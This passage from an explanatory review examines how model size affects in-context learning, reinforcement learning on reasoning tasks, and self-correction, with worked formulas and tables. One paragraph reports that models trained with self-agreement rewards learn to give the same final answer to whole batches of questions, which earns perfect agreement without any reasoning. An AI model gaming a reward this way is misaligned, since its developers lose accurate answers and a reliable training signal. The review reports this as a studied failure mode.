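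In models with two or more layers, size made surprisingly little difference. The researchers measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The improvement was about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) both in tiny two-layer models and in one with 13 billion parameters, which means they put roughly 1.5 times as much probability on the correct token. In every model with more than one layer, the improvement appeared abruptly and early in training, just as the induction heads formed.

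Models can score equally on this measure even if they make unequal use of their prompts. The larger models predicted better at every position, and they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the comparison leaves out. The comparison also measures prediction error on ordinary text, whereas Brown and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks.

The causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning is strongest for small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small attention-only transformers, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. For their largest models, they had mainly the evidence that the heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time in training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of test on bigger models. Disabling the induction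 heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy at predicting sequences from context to chance, while disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it may have had other mechanisms for the task.

Some induction heads match by category as well as by exact token. Olsson and colleagues gave their 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines in the same category as the current one. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but belonged to a different category. Copying could therefore be the basis for more abstract learning, but a handful of such heads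 can't show how much of that learning works this way.

### Recognising a familiar task

Examples can help a model without teaching it anything new. A few reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" show the model that the task is to judge sentiment, and it can then use what it learned in training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) calls this task retrieval and contrasts it with task learning, where the model infers a new rule from the examples.

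*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Min and colleagues that supports this account. Replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely lowered accuracy, so the models must have been getting the topic and format from the examples, and most of the information about the right answers from their training.

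The smallest model in the GPT-3 series had already benefited in this way. On CommitmentBank, a small test of whether a passage implies a statement, it scored 0% without examples and 42.9% with 32 of them. The largest model gained less, rising from 46.4% to 82.1%. Random guessing would beat 0%, so the examples must have corrected how the small model answered, which is much easier than learning to do the task.

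Brown and colleagues couldn't tell how much of GPT-3's few-shot performance came from recognizing tasks it had learned in training. They thought the model must have learned translation during training but probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt. On one unscrambling task, restoring rotated letters, the gain from examples grew from 4 points in the smallest model to 34 in the largest. But the gain grew by nearly the same amount on WebQuestions, which mostly tests stored facts, so this growth alone can't show whether a model is learning a task from the prompt or recognizing it.

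### Following examples that contradict the training

To separate them, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt, so that a positive review was labeled "negative" and a negative one "positive". They used six tasks with two possible answers each, including sentiment and hate speech, and gave 16 examples of each label. They scored the model's answers against the correct labels, so a model that relied on its training would score above 50% and one that followed the examples would score below 50%.

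OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels in the prompt and 22.5% with every label reversed. PaLM's lowest score was 31%. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. No model in the original GPT-3 series, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell clearly below 50%. Each score is an average over about 600 answers, so chance can't explain scores as low as 22.5% or 31%.

PaLM gives the clearest evidence that size matters, because its three versions had the same training data and method. The contrast between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 is harder to interpret because OpenAI hadn't published the newer model's size and had trained it differently. The extra training may explain the difference.

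Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words, so that a positive review might be "bar" and a negative one "foo". The model had to learn the mapping from the examples, but nothing in its training contradicted it. This was easier than following reversed labels, and how large the model had to be depended on the task. On four of the seven datasets, even small models could do better than chance. On hate speech, PaLM's accuracy jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters. On textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did well only at 540 billion.

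Instruction tuning helped models learn meaningless labels but made them worse at following reversed ones. With meaningless labels, it raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model's accuracy by 9.6 points, almost to the level of the untuned 62-billion-parameter model. With reversed labels, the tuned models' accuracy never fell below chance, even at 540 billion parameters, because tuning stopped them from overriding the mapping they had already learned.

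Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, repeated the label-reversal test with Meta's Llama models, which had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels, but their accuracy fell more as the share of reversed labels grew, while the small models' accuracy stayed roughly level. The large Llama models could override their training although they had fewer than half as many parameters as GPT-3, which couldn't. The size threshold for this ability therefore differs between model families too.

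Shi and colleagues explain the pattern with a much simpler network, a single attention layer that learns linear regression from examples. They represent model size by r, the number of independent input features the network can use. The best small network keeps the r features that vary most and ignores the rest, while a larger one uses more features.

If a task depends on features the small network ignores, no number of examples will remove the resulting error. That is the advantage of size. But if the small network already covers everything relevant, a larger one with r′ features does worse, by approximately

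extra error ≈ (r′ − r) × (S + σ²) / M.

M is the number of examples in the prompt, S is the variance of the correct labels, and σ² is the variance of the errors added to them. With M = 16, S = 1 and no label errors, going from 4 to 8 features adds 4 × 1 / 16 = 0.25 to the expected squared error. With σ² = 1, it adds 4 × (1 + 1) / 16 = 0.5. The error grows because the larger network fits chance patterns in the irrelevant features. Label errors create more of these patterns, while more examples reduce the added error.

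Shi and colleagues also tested real models by inserting irrelevant sentences into the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 mostly attended to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to the irrelevant ones as well.

The theory explains randomly wrong labels better than complete reversal, which is a consistent rule with no noise. In the regression model, reversing every label only changes the sign of the rule, and a small network can learn either sign equally well. That model has no equivalent of the association, learned in training, between the label "positive" and its usual meaning. The theory therefore helps explain why larger models are more sensitive to bad examples, but not why small language models ignore a consistent reversal.

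### What the training data contributes

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning depends on how the training data is distributed. It formed when items came in bursts and when there were many rare classes, and it was stronger when an item's meaning changed between contexts. Ordinary text has these properties. A surname may fill one news story, then not appear in the next thousand, and it may refer to someone else when it returns. Storing one fixed meaning for the surname in the parameters therefore helps little, and the model predicts better if it uses the context.

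Chan and colleagues got this result only with transformers, not with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time. But Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had produced in-context learning in both kinds of network with a small artificial dataset. Each document had a consistent underlying theme, so a model could predict better by working out the theme from the text so far. Whether the architecture matters evidently depends on the data. Xie and colleagues also found that larger models did better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same prediction error in training, so size still contributed something.

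The variety of training tasks can determine whether a model learns a new task from examples in the prompt or only recognises one it trained on. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems given as examples in a prompt. They held the model's size and the total number of training sequences constant and varied how many distinct problems those sequences came from. With up to about 64 problems, the transformer behaved as if every new problem had to be one it had trained on, so it did very well on familiar problems and couldn't solve others. With enough variety, it solved problems it had never seen. In the smaller transformers, this change came at about 2,900 distinct problems, and training for four times as long hardly changed that number.

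In-context learning can also fade with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on artificial data that the models could predict either from the context or from facts stored in their parameters. Across a range of sizes, the models first used the context, then gradually switched to stored facts, while their training error kept falling. This fading could be a problem for today's small models, which developers train on far more text than was usual in 2020.

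Natural text may protect against the effect, because it keeps introducing names and facts that no model could have stored. The improvement that Olsson and colleagues measured between the 50th and 500th tokens stayed constant for the rest of training. But they trained their small models on only about 10 billion tokens, and recent small models are trained on thousands of times as many.

Training must also last long enough for the mechanism to form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the time this takes in a simplified two-layer transformer grows with the square of the input's length.

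### Small models since 2025

Newer comparisons still find that larger models have an advantage, but a less consistent one. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses artificial formal languages, which can't have appeared in the training text. In most model families, larger models learned these languages better from examples, but in a few, a medium-sized model did best.

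Small models can also copy from the examples instead of responding to the question. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) describes tests in which models estimated details such as the number of plants from images of crops. Adding examples often increased the error, because the models repeated values from the prompt instead of reading them from the new image. The effect was especially strong in smaller models such as Gemma 4 with 2 billion parameters, but larger ones showed it too. Because copying has no size threshold, a small model can reproduce an example even when it can't do the task the example illustrates.

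*Beyond Model Size* (2026) compares image models that learn a task from example pictures. One small model had never trained on adding colour to greyscale photographs, yet it scored better at this than its largest rival, which had trained on the task and was 7,000 times its size. This is weak evidence that the small model had learned the task, because returning the grey photograph unchanged scored at least as well as any of the models.

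### When examples hurt a strong model

Examples can again become a handicap for stronger models. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that few-shot prompting lowered the performance of its reasoning model, R1. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) attributes this to R1 relying too heavily on the examples and failing to generalise beyond them. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 also favours the prompt over what it learned in training when the two conflict, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

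Examples don't always harm R1's performance. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. It scored 76.77% without examples and 91.29% with 30. The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention, which examples can reveal. A mathematics problem usually contains all the information the model needs, so examples have less to add and may draw R1 away from the way of reasoning it learned in training.

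There is good evidence for a size threshold only in following examples that contradict a model's training. That threshold varies between model families, and instruction tuning can prevent even large models from following such examples. Copying has no parameter threshold, because a model with two layers can do it. Recognizing a familiar task has no general threshold either, because examples can help a model of any size that has already learned to do some of the task.

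## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model further, using its own attempts at problems. The main reason to expect the method to need a strong model is that there is nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a right answer.

The best-known example is R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, starting from the V3 base model and giving it no worked solutions to copy. V3 has 671 billion parameters, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At 15.6%, the base model could already solve some hard problems before this training.

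### One training step

Slightly simplified, each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. It chose each token partly at random, so the attempts differed.
2. A program gave each attempt a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. For each question, the program subtracted the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own reward. The difference is the attempt's "advantage".
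4. The update made the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage slightly more likely, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage slightly less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If only one is right, it gets +0.94 and the other 15 get −0.06 each. DeepSeek also divided these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns the +0.94 into +3.9 and so gives a rare success more weight.

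If all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the question contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group. The same thing happens when all 16 attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

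1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a mixed group | Mixed groups per step of 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 26 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 32 |
| 99% | 15% | 4.8 |

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets a useful group, meaning one with both correct and incorrect answers, about once every two steps, while a model that succeeds once in ten gets 26 per step. The success rate depends on the questions as well as the model, so a small model can get as many useful groups from easier questions as a large model gets from hard ones.

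DeepSeek also rewarded attempts that put their reasoning between the right markers. Rewards could therefore differ within a group of wrong answers, but the model learned only how to format its answer from those differences.

### Counting successful groups

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) examines how rare success can be before training fails. The researchers built a puzzle world in which they controlled everything the models had learned beforehand. In one puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally opens the chest but fails at random one time in five. In about one game in 20, the lock has changed, so the key never works and only the hammer does. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice.

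The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games and varied how often those games showed a player switching tools in time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for leaving the room within a limited number of moves. Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch when the games had shown the switch in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when the rate was 1 in 232 or lower.

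In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning made the models worse at switching. Using the key still won most games, so training kept reinforcing it, and the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. The same technique can therefore help or hurt models of identical size, depending on how often they already try the right action.

Single runs were also unreliable near the boundary. The researchers tested nine rules like the one about the chest. In 138 of 210 runs, the model didn't learn to switch on any of them. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs and some of them in the other 19. The same starting model could succeed with one group size and fail with another.

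The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch tools was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched tools and solved the problem. If one attempt does this with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. The expected number is the sum of these probabilities over every group in the run. Runs with about 10 expected successful groups had a 10% chance of learning the switch, those with about 35 had a 50% chance, and those with about 80 had a 90% chance.

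Counting successful attempts instead of successful groups doesn't work, because a second win in the same group adds little. Nine of ten runs learned the switch when each run's 102,400 attempts were divided into groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. Groups of 256 allow only 400 problems, and the lock has changed in only about 20 of them, so a run can't be expected to reach 35 successful groups. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each, which took eight times the compute, raised the result to ten of ten.

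Some runs that had seemed hopeless also succeeded with a larger budget. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the models that had seen the switch in 1 of 232 decisions four or eight times as many attempts. Of 20 runs, 15 learned the switch, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. They calculate that a training run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer. Dividing the budget into eight shorter runs, each restarted from the original model, instead of using it for one long run cut the share of successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10.

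The paper's detailed results show no detectable difference in how many successful groups a run needs between models of 1.3, 10.7 and 85 million parameters, although the abstract lists model size among the settings that change this number. The learning rate mattered more, and lowering it made runs need two to three times as many successful groups. If model size also makes no difference to this number in larger models, size helps mainly by making early successes more common.

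That assumption is very uncertain, because even the largest of these models is tiny, and the figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on a 7-billion-parameter model because it didn't play the games reliably enough. Still, a long training run with many attempts per step can find even rare solutions. At R1-Zero's 512 attempts per step, a solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts would appear about 53 times in 10,400 steps.

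### Training without the right answers

The rewards described so far depend on knowing the right answer. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with two rewards that need no answer key. The majority reward goes to attempts that agree with the most common answer in their group. The certainty reward is higher when the model is more confident in the tokens it writes. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5 models solved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The last column gives results for the researchers' improved version of the majority reward.

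| Model | Before training | True answers | Majority | Certainty | Improved majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 32.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 54.2 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 74.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 15 points whether it trained on true answers or on its own majority answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained 10 points with true answers but lost everything with the majority reward.

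When the reward is based on true answers, one success in a group is enough to push the model in the right direction, but the majority reward does this only if the right answer is also the most common one. Suppose 3 of 16 attempts give the right answer, 5 agree on the same wrong answer, and the other 8 all differ. The majority reward goes to the 5 wrong attempts, and the update makes their mistake more common. The smallest model's early groups often contained no right answers, so the majority answer in those groups had to be wrong.

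The 1.5-billion-parameter model seems to break the pattern. It began at 3.8%, far below the smallest model, yet gained about 50 points with either reward. But before training it already solved 55% of GSM8K's word problems, against 26% for the smallest model, so the 3.8% probably greatly understates its mathematical ability. It may have been giving its answers in a format the grader couldn't parse. If so, much of its gain came from learning the format, and a base model's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of whether reinforcement learning will work on it.

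Roy and colleagues made the majority reward work on the smallest model with three changes. They sorted the training problems into five levels of difficulty and started with the easiest. They ignored any question on which no two attempts agreed. They also had a language model write extra problems at chosen levels of difficulty. The smallest model then reached 32.8% on MATH-500, one point below its score with true answers, and rose from 26.4% to 32.9% on GSM8K. Its score on GPQA, which tests hard science questions, fell from 28.8% to 22.7%, though both scores are close to chance. On MATH-500, the majority reward therefore had a size threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which a better choice of problems removed.

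Larger models can collapse too if training goes on long enough. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rewards of this type often improved accuracy early in training and then ruined it. The models began to give the same final answer to whole batches of different questions, which produces perfect agreement without any reasoning. At its best point, the majority reward raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 46.9% to 59.6% on MATH-500, compared with 68.3% when the reward used the true answers.

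Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so training could change only the reasoning before it. They also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a reward that rose with an answer's share of the group. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then reached 67.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 75.0%, close to its 75.1% with true answers.

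### Small models with the right answers

DeepSeek concluded that small models do better by learning from a stronger model than through direct reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the company ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained instead on R1's written solutions reached 72.6%.

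This comparison shows that another method worked better at 32 billion parameters, which is different from showing that reinforcement learning failed there. Later results also weaken the link with size. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, lists these scores for base models that went straight into reinforcement learning:

| Model after training | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
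|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | 71.0 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero (Xiaomi) | 7 billion | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen2.5 run | 32 billion | 47.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 7 billion | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zero | 7 billion | 36.7 |

The 71.0% for R1-Zero is lower than the 77.9% in DeepSeek's own paper, but other accounts from early 2025 also give 71.0%. Xiaomi's model beat DeepSeek's with less than a quarter of the parameters, and the three 7-billion-parameter models differ by almost 20 points. Oat-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero both started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the gap between them must come from the training recipe or chance. Xiaomi started from its own base model, so its lead could come from the base model, the recipe or both.

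Claims of success in even smaller models need more caution. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on R1's solutions. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on competition problems, but the retest found no significant improvement. Two other models improved on AIME 2024 but not reliably on AIME 2025, which suggests that they had adapted to the older test. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the benchmarks. AIME has so few questions that each is worth 3.3 points, so chance alone can produce an impressive gain.

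### From 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The most systematic evidence on size comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They applied the same reinforcement learning to seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and tested the results on 500 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. Within a run, the error rate L fell as a power law of the compute C that the run had used:

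log L = −k × log C + E.

E sets the starting level and k sets how fast the model learns. For a model with N parameters,

k = K / (1 + N₀/N).

K is the highest rate that a model of any size can reach, and N₀ is the size at which k is half of K. For the base models, one fit gives K = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion. The last column below, calculated from these values, shows how much of its remaining error each model would remove if the compute for reinforcement learning grew tenfold.

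| Base model | Final accuracy | Errors removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 7.0% | 1% |
| 1.5 billion | 11.6% | 3% |
| 3 billion | 18.2% | 6% |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 10% |
| 14 billion | 45.0% | 15% |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 20% |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 23% |

Reinforcement learning steadily speeds up as models get larger, and there is no single size at which it begins to work. But a model that removes only 1% of its errors when given ten times the compute will look untrainable in any ordinary experiment. A smooth curve can therefore look like a size threshold, and where that threshold appears depends on how small an improvement the researchers can detect.

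Increasing model size helps less among the largest models. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises k by about half, while going from 32 to 72 billion raises it by about a fifth. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because each training step needed less compute, so it could take more of them. A formula fitted to the models up to 32 billion parameters predicted well how fast the largest model learned. The same form of curve fitted Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, though they ended with lower accuracy than Qwen models of similar size.

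The choice of problems may make the small models look worse than they are. Tan and colleagues used a collection already filtered by difficulty, and they ordered the problems by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them. The smallest model ended at 7% on problems like these, but the same base model reached 33.8% on MATH-500 in Roy and colleagues' experiment.

Two further findings match the results from the puzzle world. Repeating the same problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using new ones, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting. Small groups worked better when compute was limited, and groups of 32 worked better when it was plentiful.

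The gains mostly stayed within mathematics. Scores on programming and science questions hardly moved, and the 14-billion-parameter models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Can training start from zero success?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

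"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each (pass@1), but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

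Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is close to 100% because it will almost certainly solve both problems within 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 drops to 50%.

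Base models given hundreds of tries could score well through lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. Of 25 GSM8K problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, whereas training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

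*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which reinforcement learning took a model from no successes to complete mastery. The task comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model's training data could have included solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

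Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled, because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then trained in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This gave partial credit to programs that worked on some tapes. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%.
2. They switched to a reward for passing every test case. For about 450 steps, fully correct programs remained below 1%. Then the success rate jumped, and the model went on to solve all 100 test puzzles.

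A model that scores 0% at pass@128 may still succeed occasionally. No successes in 12,800 attempts suggests a success rate below about 0.02%. The second stage made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 in 450 steps, so even a rate of 0.01% would have produced around 35 successes. But ordinary training of the same model stalled, so the partial credit evidently mattered. It meant that better attempts could be rewarded more than worse ones before any of them was completely right.

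Reinforcement learning therefore requires a model's attempts to earn different rewards, but none of them has to succeed fully, because partial credit can also make the rewards differ. Partial credit isn't always enough, though. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the partial credit with practice on related puzzles. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape prepared the model for the target family because the target task needed that skill, while puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the tape as a number didn't prepare it.

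These results don't contradict Yue and colleagues' measurements, which covered ordinary pass-or-fail training on broad collections of problems. Sun and colleagues used 742 training puzzles of a single type and a reward designed to get the model past a zero success rate. Their starting model had also been trained extensively after its base stage, so the experiment doesn't show what a 4-billion-parameter base model could do.

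A little outside help can also get a model past a zero success rate. Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find the ones at the edge of a model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

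Occasional success isn't always enough either. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves this with a small example. A model sees a prompt of 1 or 2, with equal probability, then chooses 1 or 2 twice. Choosing 1 both times always earns the reward. Choosing 2 both times earns it only when the prompt is 1, and mixed choices never earn it.

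Suppose the model picks 1 with probability p each time. If its first choice is 1, it wins when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If its first choice is 2, it wins when the second is also 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. Training favours the better first choice, so it moves towards 1 only if

p > (1 − p)/2, or equivalently p > 1/3.

If p starts below one third, the model learns to choose 2 every time and gets stuck at a 50% success rate. A model that starts with p = 0.3 wins 33.5% of the time and one that starts with p = 0.4 wins 34%, but training takes the first to 50% and the second to 100%.

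## Self-critique and self-correction

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a program to check answers. In self-critique, the model checks its own answer and revises it if it finds a fault. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM. The model had to calculate the price per razor in cents when Heather buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with the second pack free and a $2 coupon. PaLM 2 counted the price of both packs and answered 75. When the researchers prompted it to look for flaws in that solution, it identified that one pack was free and gave the correct answer, 25.

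Any of the three steps can fail. A model may overlook its error, find an error that isn't there, or find a real one and fail to fix it. Researchers call self-correction "intrinsic" when the model relies only on its own judgment, and "extrinsic" when a software test, a search result or another model provides the feedback. A model that improves with extrinsic feedback can revise its work, but may still be unable to judge it unaided.

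### When revision pays

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability a. When it revises, it spoils a right answer with probability k and repairs a wrong one with probability c. Its accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − k) + (1 − a)c.

Revision therefore helps only when the repairs outnumber the losses:

(1 − a)c > ak, or equivalently a < c/(c + k).

| | a | k | c | Accuracy after revision | Break-even value of a |
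|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.20 |
| Stronger model | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.754 | 0.89 |
| Very accurate model | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.934 | 0.89 |

In every 100 questions, the weak model repairs 3.5 answers and spoils 6, while the stronger model repairs 7.5 and spoils 2.1. The third model revises with the same skill as the second but starts with only 5 wrong answers, so it repairs 1.25 and spoils 2.85. Self-correction can therefore lower the accuracy of a model that already gets most answers right, as well as that of a weak one.

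Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique* and measured both rates for eleven models, prompting them to revise just by asking the question again. The table shows their GSM8K results for seven of the models, in percent. The break-even column is calculated from the two rates.

| Model | First answer | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even | After revision |
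|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | 61.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 58 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek, 67 billion | 82.4 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 80 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 71.0 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 84 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 90.7 | 2.7 | 48.1 | 95 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 91.9 | 0.6 | 14.5 | 96 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 95.7 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 99 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 3.2 | 23.9 | 88 | 92.1 |

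GPT-4 Turbo matches the third case above almost exactly, and it lost 1.5 points. In each of the three families, the larger model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, which raises the ceiling. The repair rate hardly grew with size, and in two families it fell. The larger models' remaining errors are on harder problems, though, so an equal repair rate is still a better performance. The repair rate varied far more with model family than with size. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters repaired 45% of its wrong answers, while DeepSeek with 67 billion repaired 4%. One of the smallest models had the largest overall gain, 7 points.

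The wording of the prompt can also turn a gain into a loss. When Yang and colleagues encouraged the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to find errors, it corrected slightly more of its wrong answers, 47.9%, but changed 22.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. By the formula, its accuracy would fall from 71% to about 69%. With a prompt that stressed confidence in the first answer, it would rise to about 76%. The model and the problems are the same in both cases, so anyone stating a size threshold for self-correction has to specify the prompt as well.

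*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) finds that k and c stay roughly constant over repeated rounds of self-correction. If so, accuracy moves towards the break-even value c/(c + k) wherever it starts. The stronger model in the first table would rise from 0.70 to 0.754, then 0.793, and eventually level off at 0.89, while the very accurate one would fall to the same level.

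### Large models that made their answers worse

In 2023, researchers reported large gains from self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that several of these gains depended on help that a real user couldn't give. In two of the earlier experiments, the researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as the model was right. The model therefore had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, so revision couldn't lower the score. Under this rule, even switching to another option at random would raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

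Huang and colleagues had a model answer, write a review of its answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. They ran this procedure with and without the correct answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no help | Stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
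| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | not reported |

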